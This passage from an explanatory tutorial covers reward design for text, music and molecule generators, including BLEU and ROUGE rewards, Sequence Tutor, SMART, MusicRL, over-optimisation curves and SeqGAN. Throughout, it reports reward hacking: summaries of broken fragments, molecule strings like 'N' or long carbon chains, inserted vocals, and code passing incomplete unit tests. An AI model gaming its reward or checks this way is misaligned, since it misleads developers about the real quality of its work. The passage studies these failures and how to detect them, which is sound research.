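| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric improved most when it was the reward. Training on CIDEr also raised all the others, while training on METEOR lowered the other three below their starting points. Combining several metrics did no better overall than CIDEr alone.

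The captions did improve in some visible ways. For a picture of a boat beside a building, the likelihood-trained models wrote "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After reward training, they wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". The typical probability the models assigned to each word of their top caption also rose from about 0.29 to 0.82.

But the scores soon stopped reflecting human quality. On the public evaluation server, an ensemble of four reward-trained models scored 35.2 on BLEU-4 and 114.7 on CIDEr, while the human captions of Chen and colleagues had scored 21.7 and 85.4 on the same scale with five references. The models had learned the phrasing that captions tend to share, whereas a person loses points for describing something unusual. Captioning researchers still kept the approach, and *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025)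 applies GRPO to the task as a successor to the greedy baseline.

### Higher scores without better text

Human ratings showed the problem in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a network on news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward, then asked five people to rate each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
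|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network trained on reward alone had the best ROUGE score and the worst summaries. Its summary of a motor-racing report ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained network's summary, which used complete sentences, scored 41.6. The fragments contained words from the reference, and ROUGE doesn't measure grammar. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

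Adding the likelihood loss to the objective repaired the damage, because that loss penalises improbable fragments. The combined objective lost about half of the ROUGE gain but produced the summaries that people rated highest. Even so, the network's ROUGE scores were close to those from simply copying the first three sentences of each article, which scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a larger test, for which Google's developers wrote a sentence-level substitute for BLEU called GLEU. BLEU works better on whole test sets than on single sentences, where long n-grams seldom match. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. The training objective also included a small likelihood term, and the baseline was the mean reward of 15 samples.

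On English-to-French translation, reward training raised the score of an ensemble of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16 BLEU. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations averaged 4.82. The paper suggests that the ratings may not have risen because the sample was small, because the BLEU gain was small, or because BLEU may not match what readers value. On English-to-German, reward training did not improve the test score of single models.

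Tuning the search, which takes less computation than reward training, achieved part of the same gain. With a plain search for the most probable translation, reward training raised BLEU on the French development set from 30.3 to 32.0. Tuning the search to favour complete translations of suitable length raised the likelihood-trained model's score to 31.4, and reward training then added only 0.8. The developers did not use reward training in their experiments on Google's production data.

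### Did the reward cause the gains in translation?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward contributed anything. They trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

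A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, so it leaves the logits unchanged on average, but individual updates still change the distribution. In the weather example, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a reward of 1 for every token, no baseline and a step size of 1, whichever token the program draws gains probability. Averaged over the three possible draws, one update lowers entropy from 1.03 to 0.92 and raises the largest probability from 0.50 to 0.60.

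Choshen and colleagues called this sharpening the peakiness effect. In their BLEU-trained system, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. They suspected that the sharpening explained much of the gain, because sharper distributions produce fewer odd words.

They also argued that REINFORCE rarely finds better words. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten initially most probable tokens and 0 for the rest. The best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed after a million steps. In the real system, when the most probable token was wrong, the reference token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

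Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the outcome depends on how much the system has left to learn. They too found gains of only about 0.5 BLEU on data the system had already trained on. They then moved a system trained on WMT15 texts to the talk subtitles of IWSLT14.

| Further training on the new texts | BLEU | Rise in the top token's probability |
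|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 27.08 | 104% |
| Maximum likelihood on human translations | 29.38 | 25% |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution most and gained nothing, though it gained 0.09 with a learning rate ten times smaller. Minimum risk training, which samples five translations and compares them, did best among the reward methods. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this method does not maximise the expected reward, but the flaw evidently did little harm here.

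The studies disagree about baselines. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting one stopped their system from learning, and took this as a sign that the reward had not caused the learning. Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained almost 2 BLEU points from a baseline, which lets an update push the system away from a bad translation. Their result is the stronger evidence that a translation system can learn from rewards. The early gains of half a point still need to be checked against a control with constant reward. The reward also did not fully replace human translations, which gave 29.38.

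Translation researchers later changed the reward. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) uses learned rating models as the reward and checks the results with BLEURT, a neural metric not used in training. The system scores slightly higher on BLEURT with reinforcement learning than without it.

### Music rules in Sequence Tutor

A melody has no reference to match, so Jaques and colleagues based their reward on a composition textbook. They first trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Sequence Tutor then improved this network with Q-learning rather than a policy gradient. A Q-learning network estimates the total reward to come from continuing the melody with each possible next note. Training moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate for the following step. The generator favours notes with high estimates.

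The reward at each step was ln p + r/c, where p is the probability the reference model gave the note, r is the score from the music rules, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Setting c = 0.5 doubled the rule score. Two variants, Ψ-learning and G-learning, added an entropy term, which turns the objective into reward minus a KL penalty.

The rules rewarded melodies for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolving large leaps, preferring harmonious intervals, and playing and repeating motifs (short musical figures). They also rewarded a highest and a lowest note that each occurred only once, and penalised repeated notes and melodies that closely resembled themselves one to three beats later. Each excessive repetition subtracted 100 points, while a unique highest or lowest note added only 3, at the end of the melody. Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000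 melodies from each model.

| Measure | Before | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
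| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |

The heavily penalised behaviour disappeared, but unique highest notes became rarer. Jaques and colleagues attributed the decline to the small reward for these notes. Their discount factor probably contributed, because it halved a reward's value for every step of delay. Ten notes before the end, the 3-point reward was worth 0.003 points.

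The motif scores also show that a rule can produce the behavior it rewards without achieving its purpose. A motif gives a melody a theme when it is repeated. About three-quarters of the notes belonged to a motif, but only one in a thousand belonged to a repeated one.

In a listening test with 192 ratings, people compared pairs of melodies and preferred those from all three tuned models to those from the original model. They also preferred the Q and Ψ melodies to the G melodies. These results support the music rules, but the test left out a model trained on the rules alone, so it cannot be used to tell whether staying near the reference model made the melodies more pleasant. The rules-only model had drifted so far that the reference model assigned its notes an average probability of about 0.026, no better than random choice among the 38 possible actions.

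### Computed properties of molecules

In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues generated molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters. Chemistry software scored each string for validity, ease of synthesis, resemblance to known drugs and logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent rather than in water. The reward also penalised unrealistically large carbon rings.

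The model exploited the reward in two ways. It repeatedly wrote "N", a valid one-character molecule, or it wrote "CCCCC…", a chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for strings with a longer run of carbon atoms than any in the training data.

After the patch, the share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, ease of synthesis improved and mean logP rose from 2.07 to 4.21, but the drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The model still tended to generate simple, carbon-rich molecules, which are more likely to be valid and score well on logP. The penalties ruled out the extreme cases but did not remove the incentive that produced them. Rewarding logP within a target range would address that incentive more directly than a reward that keeps rising with logP.

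### Weights, partial credit and penalties

A reward component's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies among the samples. Suppose GRPO scores four melodies with Sequence Tutor's two known weights. One repeats a note and gets −100, one gets 0, and two get 3 for a unique highest note. The advantages are −1.73, 0.53, 0.60 and 0.60, so the update barely distinguishes 0 from 3. Once no melody is penalized for repetition, scores of 0, 0, 3 and 3 give advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. Differences in the smaller rewards therefore have little effect until the generator learns to avoid the very large penalty. Developers can check for this problem by logging each component separately and comparing how widely it varies within a group.

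Multiplying all the reward weights by the same number changes nothing in GRPO, because the division by the standard deviation cancels it. In a method without that division, larger weights make the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward.

A sparse reward, such as a single score for a correct solution, gives the generator no signal until it succeeds. Developers often add partial credit to make the reward denser. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial credit can backfire when the generator is much more likely to write a partly correct answer than a fully correct one. Policy gradient weights each outcome by its probability times its advantage, so a rare, fully correct answer has little effect on the update.

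Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.01 for a correct answer, 0.30 for a partly correct one and 0.69 for a wrong one. The table compares two rewards for the partly correct answer.

| Partial credit | Average reward | Push on correct | Push on partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0084 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.003 |

With partial credit, the mediocre answer receives twelve times the push of the correct one. Shang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training can stall near such answers arbitrarily long, so a reward that wrongly scores them as failures may work better. The proof assumes a simplified policy, one prompt and exact gradients. With real samples, partial credit might be the only signal for a generator that almost never succeeds. Partial credit is therefore most useful early in training, and a developer can reduce it once correct answers appear regularly.

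Penalties work best when they mark the limits of acceptable output. Sequence Tutor's patch took those limits from the training data instead of guessing a threshold. A rule that must never be broken may not belong in the reward. Paulus and colleagues noticed that human summaries almost never repeat a three-word sequence, so during generation their program gave zero probability to any word that would complete such a repeat. This guarantees that no three-word sequence repeats, without competing with other rewards.

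### Rewards that check an answer

By 2025, the best-known hand-written rewards were the answer checks used to train reasoning models on mathematics and code. For mathematics, the prompt specifies a fixed format for the final answer, so that a program can extract it and return 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike BLEU, this check does not depend on wording, so two very different solutions can both earn full reward.

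Shang and colleagues classify these rewards as imperfect proxies, although developers call them verifiable. Mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If one answer in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the model guessed it or derived it soundly. A formal proof checker verifies every step, but only if the model writes in the checker's formal language.

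A checker can also misread an answer, for example by rejecting "1/2" when the stored solution is "0.5". Random errors do limited harm, since rejecting one correct answer in ten only reduces the expected reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.9. Systematic errors are more serious. A checker that consistently rejects fractions teaches the model to write decimals whether or not they are appropriate.

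Unit tests check code on only some inputs. If none of the tests for a sorting function contains duplicate numbers, a function that deletes duplicates passes them all. How much such a gap matters depends on the starting model. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards have a negligible effect on training if they are for outputs the starting model almost never produces. But these outputs must be exponentially rarer for the result to hold over longer training, so it offers little protection in a long run. Before training, a developer can look for gaps by sampling many answers from the starting model and reading those that pass.

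Answer checking also works only for problems whose answers a program can recognise. It can confirm the result of a calculation but not whether the explanation is clear, and it cannot score an essay or a melody.

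## Using a trained rating model as the reward

A rating model can reward qualities that no hand-written program can check, such as how enjoyable a melody is. Developers collect people's judgements of a sample of music, train a network to predict them and then freeze it. The network can score far more outputs than people could listen to.

### Learning from scores and comparisons

In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict raters' scores for speech, sound effects and music. They collected three ratings for each of about 97,000 clips, on a scale from 1 to 10 for each of four qualities, including "content enjoyment". The training loss is the squared error plus the absolute error, so an error of 1 gives a loss of 2 and an error of 2 gives a loss of 6.

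Training on scores assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, argue that scales drift between people and between sessions, especially for music. Comparisons avoid this problem, because a listener only has to choose between clips A and B. The rating model gives each clip a score s, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, converts the difference into a probability:

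P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The Bradley-Terry loss is −ln σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)). If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted probability that a listener prefers A is σ(1) = 0.731. If the listener chooses A, the loss is 0.313 and the gradient pushes the two scores apart with strength 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. If the listener chooses B, the loss is 1.313 and the gradient pushes the scores towards each other with strength 0.731. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the loss, so only differences between scores have meaning. This is not a problem in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean.

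Kim and colleagues trained their model on about 17,500 comparisons, and it correctly predicted 71% of held-out choices. Its accuracy was about 46% for pairs with nearly equal scores and 97% for pairs with the largest differences. Small differences in reward may therefore be noise, which GRPO can magnify when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### SMART: tuning a piano model for predicted enjoyment

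In *SMART* (2025), Jonason, Casini and Sturm tuned a small piano model using the enjoyment score from Tjandra and colleagues' rating model. The generator writes MIDI, a notation that specifies which notes to play, when and how hard. A program turned each output into sound with a sampled piano, and the rating model scored the first ten seconds. The policy gradient did not require differentiating the rendering program.

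At each of 200 steps, the generator wrote eight completions for each of eight prompts, which specified only a time signature and a tempo. GRPO updated the generator on these 64 samples with a KL coefficient of 0.04. Training took 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Fourteen people from a university computer science department then rated excerpts, each about ten seconds long, on a scale from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced them. After allowing for differences between listeners, Jonason and colleagues estimated that tuning raised the average rating from 4.08 by 1.22 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83, p = 0.002). The tuned model wrote more notes and more simultaneous notes, left no empty beats and varied its loudness more. The original model had sometimes written very sparse music, so part of the improvement may come from filling gaps.

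The rating model often predicted higher enjoyment for the tuned outputs than for famous recordings. Jonason and colleagues took this as a sign of the rating model's limitations, not of superhuman piano music. The table gives some of these predictions for ten-second excerpts.

| Excerpt | Enjoyment | Production quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chopin waltz, played by Ashkenazy | 7.60 | 7.50 |
| Oscar Peterson, live | 7.48 | 7.70 |
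| Mozart sonata, played by Haebler | 6.95 | 6.71 |
| Cage sonata for prepared piano | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| Silence | 3.24 | 6.74 |
| White noise | 2.37 | 4.79 |

Silence scored slightly higher for production quality than the Mozart recording. The same ten MIDI files averaged between 5.35 and 6.60 for enjoyment, depending on which of five sets of sampled sounds was used. Jonason and colleagues kept the sounds fixed during tuning, so the generator could raise its score only by changing the notes.

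Jonason and colleagues also trained for 1,000 steps, once with the KL penalty and once without it. Both runs raised the predicted enjoyment further but caused mode collapse, greatly reducing variety. The researchers averaged 1,000 outputs into one chart of pitch against time. Varied music gives a blurred chart, but these charts showed distinct patterns because many outputs placed the same notes at the same times. A KL coefficient of 0.04 was therefore too weak to preserve variety over 1,000 steps. The listening test covered only the 200-step model, so it doesn't show whether individual excerpts from the longer runs sounded worse.

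The program of Tjandra and colleagues scores longer recordings by averaging the scores of successive ten-second windows. A ten-second window is too short to show whether a theme returns, a passage builds towards a later climax or the ending suits the beginning. Shuffling the full windows would leave the score unchanged, and a good passage repeated for three minutes would score as well as the passage alone. The SMART listeners also heard only short excerpts, so these problems could not show up in their ratings.

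### MusicRL and its successors

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) tuned Google's MusicLM, which generates audio from text descriptions, on a much larger set of human judgements. Users of a public website typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one. This produced about 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained a rating model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, then tuned MusicLM using REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a KL penalty.

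The rating model predicted only 60% of held-out choices. Members of the research team also agreed with the users in 60% of 156 comparisons, which suggests that much of the error came from differences in taste. Users chose the clip that better matched the prompt in 51.6% of comparisons and the clip with better sound quality in 53.3%, so they were responding to something else as well.

Cideron and colleagues also trained one version on automatic scores for sound quality and how well the music matched the text, and another on those scores and then on user preferences. Experienced listeners compared each version with MusicLM. The win rates exclude ties.

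| Reward | Training steps at the chosen checkpoint | Win rate against MusicLM |
|---|---|---|
| Text match and sound quality | 10,000 | 83% |
| User preferences | 2,000 | 74% |
| Text match and sound quality, then user preferences | 10,000 + 1,000 | 87% |

A rating model with 60% accuracy could still produce a clear improvement because random errors partly cancel over many samples.

Later work has tried to rate longer pieces. *MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a rating model on experts' scores for 2,199 complete songs. The model writes a short critique before it predicts five scores. On 733 comparisons from other music generators, it agreed with listeners 71.4% of the time, against 70.8% for an earlier model that predicts scores directly, a difference of only four comparisons. GRPO training on the new model's scores improved a song generator on all nine automatic measures,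 but five of these measures come from a model trained on the same collection of expert ratings, so they are not an independent check.

Other developers use a general audio-language model as the judge and give it written criteria. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, tuned a generator this way without collecting any ratings. Listeners preferred the tuned model in 36 of 52 judgements, or 69%, but the 95% interval ran from 48% to 89%. When another judge scored all seven criteria at once, it gave them all the same score on more than 98% of clips. Training with that judge raised all seven scores while three outside measures fell.

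Some developers skip the rating model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on about 2,000 pairs chosen from experts' rankings. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO first and then training the generator directly on rating models for musicality, lyric accuracy and match to the prompt. WanSong's developers consider the direct training better at fine details but easier to hack.

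### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation begins when the reward keeps rising but true quality no longer does. Measuring it with people would require many judgements throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" rating model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller rating models. They then trained a language model with PPO on a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the training score kept rising.

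For reinforcement learning, the gold score relative to its starting value followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL(π‖π_initial)

Here π is the current generator and π_initial is the generator before reward training. The constants α and β depend on the experiment. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The derivative is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

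| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | about 0 |

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap between score and true quality. The first is random error in the ratings. If a score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, only half of any rise in the score is real. Such error makes the improvement smaller than it appears but cannot make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the generator moving away from the rating model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data but stop improving beyond a certain length.

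In a similar example from music, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, trained a generator to produce music with a requested TuneJury score. The scores partly tracked the presence of vocals, so the generator learned to insert voice-like sounds into instrumental music. Scoring only the instrumental part of each training clip brought the output closer to real instrumental recordings.

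In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger rating models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the rating models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their gold model did not make human mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only looks correct, so the experiments may understate reward hacking in practice.

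*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits the curve for DPO and similar methods, which skip the rating model. It uses GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

More recent experiments show the same pattern with GRPO. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to judge each answer against written criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

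Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by dropping a random selection of criteria at each training step. On science questions, leaving out about half of them reduced the fall from 21.5 to 16.4 points. The peak rose only from 67.5% to 69.8%, so stopping training near the peak would have helped far more than changing the reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a generator can improve with a given number of comparisons. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), so the largest useful K grows only with the logarithm of M. Ignoring constants, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6, which allows about 58% more divergence and 25% more gain.

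Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the predicted curve fitted the results closely. But they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed generator instead of training it. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than selection for the same improvement, so a KL limit measured with selection would be too strict for policy-gradient training.

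### Choosing a stopping point

The training reward keeps rising after quality has peaked, so a developer needs a second measure of quality to decide when to stop. This measure must not be used in training, and it should be applied to prompts outside the training set. It can be a stronger judge, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, or a rating model trained on different data. The developer saves a checkpoint at each evaluation and returns to the best one once the score on this second measure has clearly declined.

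Evaluations must be frequent enough to catch the peak. Wang and colleagues trained a music generator to include requested instruments, using a language model as the judge, and checked its output with a separate instrument detector every 10 updates. The detector's score peaked at update 20 and was below its starting value by update 30. Evaluating every 50 updates would have missed the improvement. Wang and colleagues recommend fixing the stopping rule in advance. Stopping after three successive evaluations below the best score, for example, avoids reacting to a single noisy result.

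*EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules in simulated training runs. A rule based on an outside evaluation score was right 98% of the time when it flagged a run as over-optimised, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. Two simpler rules saved a similar amount of computation, but stopping every run at a fixed point cut short many healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only about half as many over-optimised ones. Because these figures come from simulation, errors are likely to be more common with real evaluation scores.

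People should make the final choice among the best few checkpoints. Cideron and colleagues trained on user preferences for 5,000 steps, then chose the model from step 2,000 by examining the scores and listening to the music. Listeners should hear many outputs from each checkpoint so that they can also notice mode collapse.

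## Training a discriminator to supply the reward

Unlike a frozen rating model, a discriminator can adapt to unfamiliar kinds of output, because the training program keeps updating it on the generator's latest sequences. It needs no human ratings, only a collection of real sequences. But it measures how closely the output resembles that collection, which is not always the same as quality, and the generator has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

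### SeqGAN step by step

In the SeqGAN algorithm of Yu and colleagues, the generator is a small recurrent network that writes sequences of a fixed length. The discriminator is a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in windows ranging from one token to the whole sequence. It outputs D, the estimated probability that a sequence is real. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program trains the generator on real sequences by maximum likelihood until it stops improving.
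2. It copies the generator. The copy, called the rollout policy, will complete unfinished sequences.
3. The generator writes a set of sequences, and the program trains the discriminator on these and the real ones. The loss is −ln D for a real sequence and −ln(1 − D) for a generated one.
4. The generator writes a new sequence. After each token except the last, the rollout policy completes the sequence N times, and the program averages the discriminator's scores for the completions. For the last token, it uses the score of the finished sequence.
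5. The program multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by that token's average score, adds up the results and updates the generator. It carries out steps 4 and 5 a set number of times, called g-steps.
6. The generator writes as many new sequences as there are real ones, and the program trains the discriminator on both sets for k epochs (passes through the data). It repeats this with fresh generated sequences for a set number of d-steps.
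7. The program copies the updated generator into the rollout policy and returns to step 4.

Suppose N is 4 and the generator writes the melody C, E, G. The completions after C score 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so C gets their average, 0.3, as its weight. The completions after C, E average 0.6, so E gets 0.6. The finished melody scores 0.5, so G gets 0.5. The published update has no baseline, so all three weights are positive, and good tokens become more probable relative to the others only because their weights are larger.

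### What an ideal discriminator outputs

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the best possible discriminator for a given generator. Let p(y) be the probability of a sequence y in the real data and π(y) its probability under the generator. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and generated sequences, y contributes the following to its loss:

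−p(y) ln D(y) − π(y) ln(1 − D(y))

The derivative with respect to D(y) is −p/D + π/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y))

In the earlier melody example, half the real melodies end on C and half on G, while the generator ends on C nine times in ten. The ideal discriminator gives C a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 and G a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833. C is a good ending, but the generator uses it too often, so a melody ending on C is more likely to be generated than real.

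The logit of a probability D is ln[D/(1 − D)]. For the ideal discriminator, D/(1 − D) = p/π, so the logit is the log ratio of the two probabilities:

ln[D(y)/(1 − D(y))] = ln[p(y)/π(y)]

Here the logits are −0.588 for C and 1.609 for G. Their average, weighted by the generator's probabilities, is 0.9 × (−0.588) + 0.1 × 1.609 = −0.368. For any pair of distributions, this average equals minus the KL divergence from the generator to the data, KL(π‖p).

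Using the logit as the reward therefore reduces this divergence. By the product rule,

∇KL(π‖p) = Σ ln[π(y)/p(y)] ∇π(y) + Σ ∇π(y)

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The first sum is the negative of the policy gradient for the reward ln(p/π), so a small step that raises the average logit lowers KL(π‖p). This result holds only while the discriminator is ideal for the current generator, so the program must retrain the discriminator as the generator changes.

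KL(π‖p) penalises a generator more for producing unrealistic output than for omitting kinds of real output. Suppose 1% of a generator's melodies belong to a kind that makes up only one in a million real melodies, and the rest match the data. KL(π‖p) is then 0.082. If the generator instead omits a kind that makes up 1% of real melodies, and otherwise matches the data, KL(π‖p) is only 0.010. Maximum-likelihood training minimises KL(p‖π), which is 0.010 in the first case and infinite in the second. An exact match to the data would bring both divergences to zero, so the choice between them matters when the generator cannot achieve one.

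If the generator matched the data, the ideal discriminator would output 0.5 for every sequence. All rewards would be equal, so the policy gradient would average zero. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out this consequence in generative adversarial imitation learning, which applies the same idea to copying an expert's actions. After fully successful training, the discriminator therefore cannot be used to rate output, because it no longer separates good output from bad.

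### Choosing the form of the reward

SeqGAN uses D as the reward, but any increasing function of D would also favour realistic sequences. The table compares four choices. In the last column, m is an equal mixture of the data and the generator's output, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(π‖m).

| Reward | At D = 0.01 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.99 | What an ideal discriminator's reward reduces |
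|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | KL(p‖m) |
| ln D | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | KL(π‖p) − 2 JSD |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 2 JSD |
| Logit | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | KL(π‖p) |

The logit is the sum of ln D and −ln(1 − D), and the divergences in the last column add up in the same way. Arjovsky and Bottou proved the result for ln D in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). They noted that the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) term, −2 JSD, pushes the generator away from the data, which looks like a flaw. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise pairs the log ratio with KL(π‖p) and the equivalent of −ln(1 − D) with the JSD.

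The forms differ most when all generated sequences score badly, as they often do early in training. If two sequences score 0.0001 and 0.0002, D and −ln(1 − D) differ between them by only about 0.0001, while ln D and the logit differ by 0.69. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended ln D over −ln(1 − D) for this reason. Between scores of 0.98 and 0.99, ln D differs by only about 0.01, while −ln(1 − D) and the logit differ by about 0.7.

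The sign of the reward matters if the program adds up one reward per token and sequences can vary in length. A reward of ln D is always negative, so the generator can raise its total by stopping early, while −ln(1 − D) is always positive and favours long sequences. The logit can be positive or negative. SeqGAN's sequences had a fixed length, so this bias did not arise.

### Results on artificial sequences, poems and folk tunes

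Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data from an oracle, a recurrent network with random parameters. The oracle generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. Because it can compute the probability of any sequence, they also used it to score the trained generators. The loss was the average negative log-probability that the oracle assigned to 100,000 sequences from each generator, so lower was better.

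The loss was 10.310 for random tokens, 9.038 after likelihood training, 8.946 after training with BLEU as the reward and 8.736 for SeqGAN. Scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces the real input tokens with generated ones during likelihood training, reached 8.985. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, later reported a loss of 5.750 for the oracle's own sequences, which serve as the real data. By that figure, SeqGAN closed about 9% of the gap between likelihood training and real data.

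This loss measures only how plausible the sequences are, so a generator that always wrote one highly probable sequence would score very well. Part of the gain could therefore come from sharpening the generator's distribution, an effect Choshen and colleagues later found in translation with a constant reward. Sharpening is less likely to explain SeqGAN's lead over the BLEU reward, because the same kind of policy-gradient update produced both results.

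Yu and colleagues then trained generators on 16,394 classical Chinese poems of 20 characters each, 11,092 paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches and 695 folk tunes. Seventy experts judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a human or a machine. Twenty were real, 20 came from the likelihood-trained generator and 20 from SeqGAN. The first row of the table gives the share of judgements that a poem was written by a human.

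| Test | Likelihood training | SeqGAN | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, judged human | 0.4165 | 0.5356 | 0.6011 |
| Poems, BLEU-2 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.746 |
| Speeches, BLEU-4 | 0.416 | 0.427 | – |
| Folk tunes, BLEU-4 | 0.921 | 0.941 | – |
| Folk tunes, mean squared error (lower is better) | 22.38 | 20.62 | – |

The expert test is the strongest evidence here, because SeqGAN's poems closed almost two-thirds of the gap between poems from a likelihood-trained model and real poems. But the test used only 20 poems from each source, and the experts mistook real poems for machine output 40% of the time.

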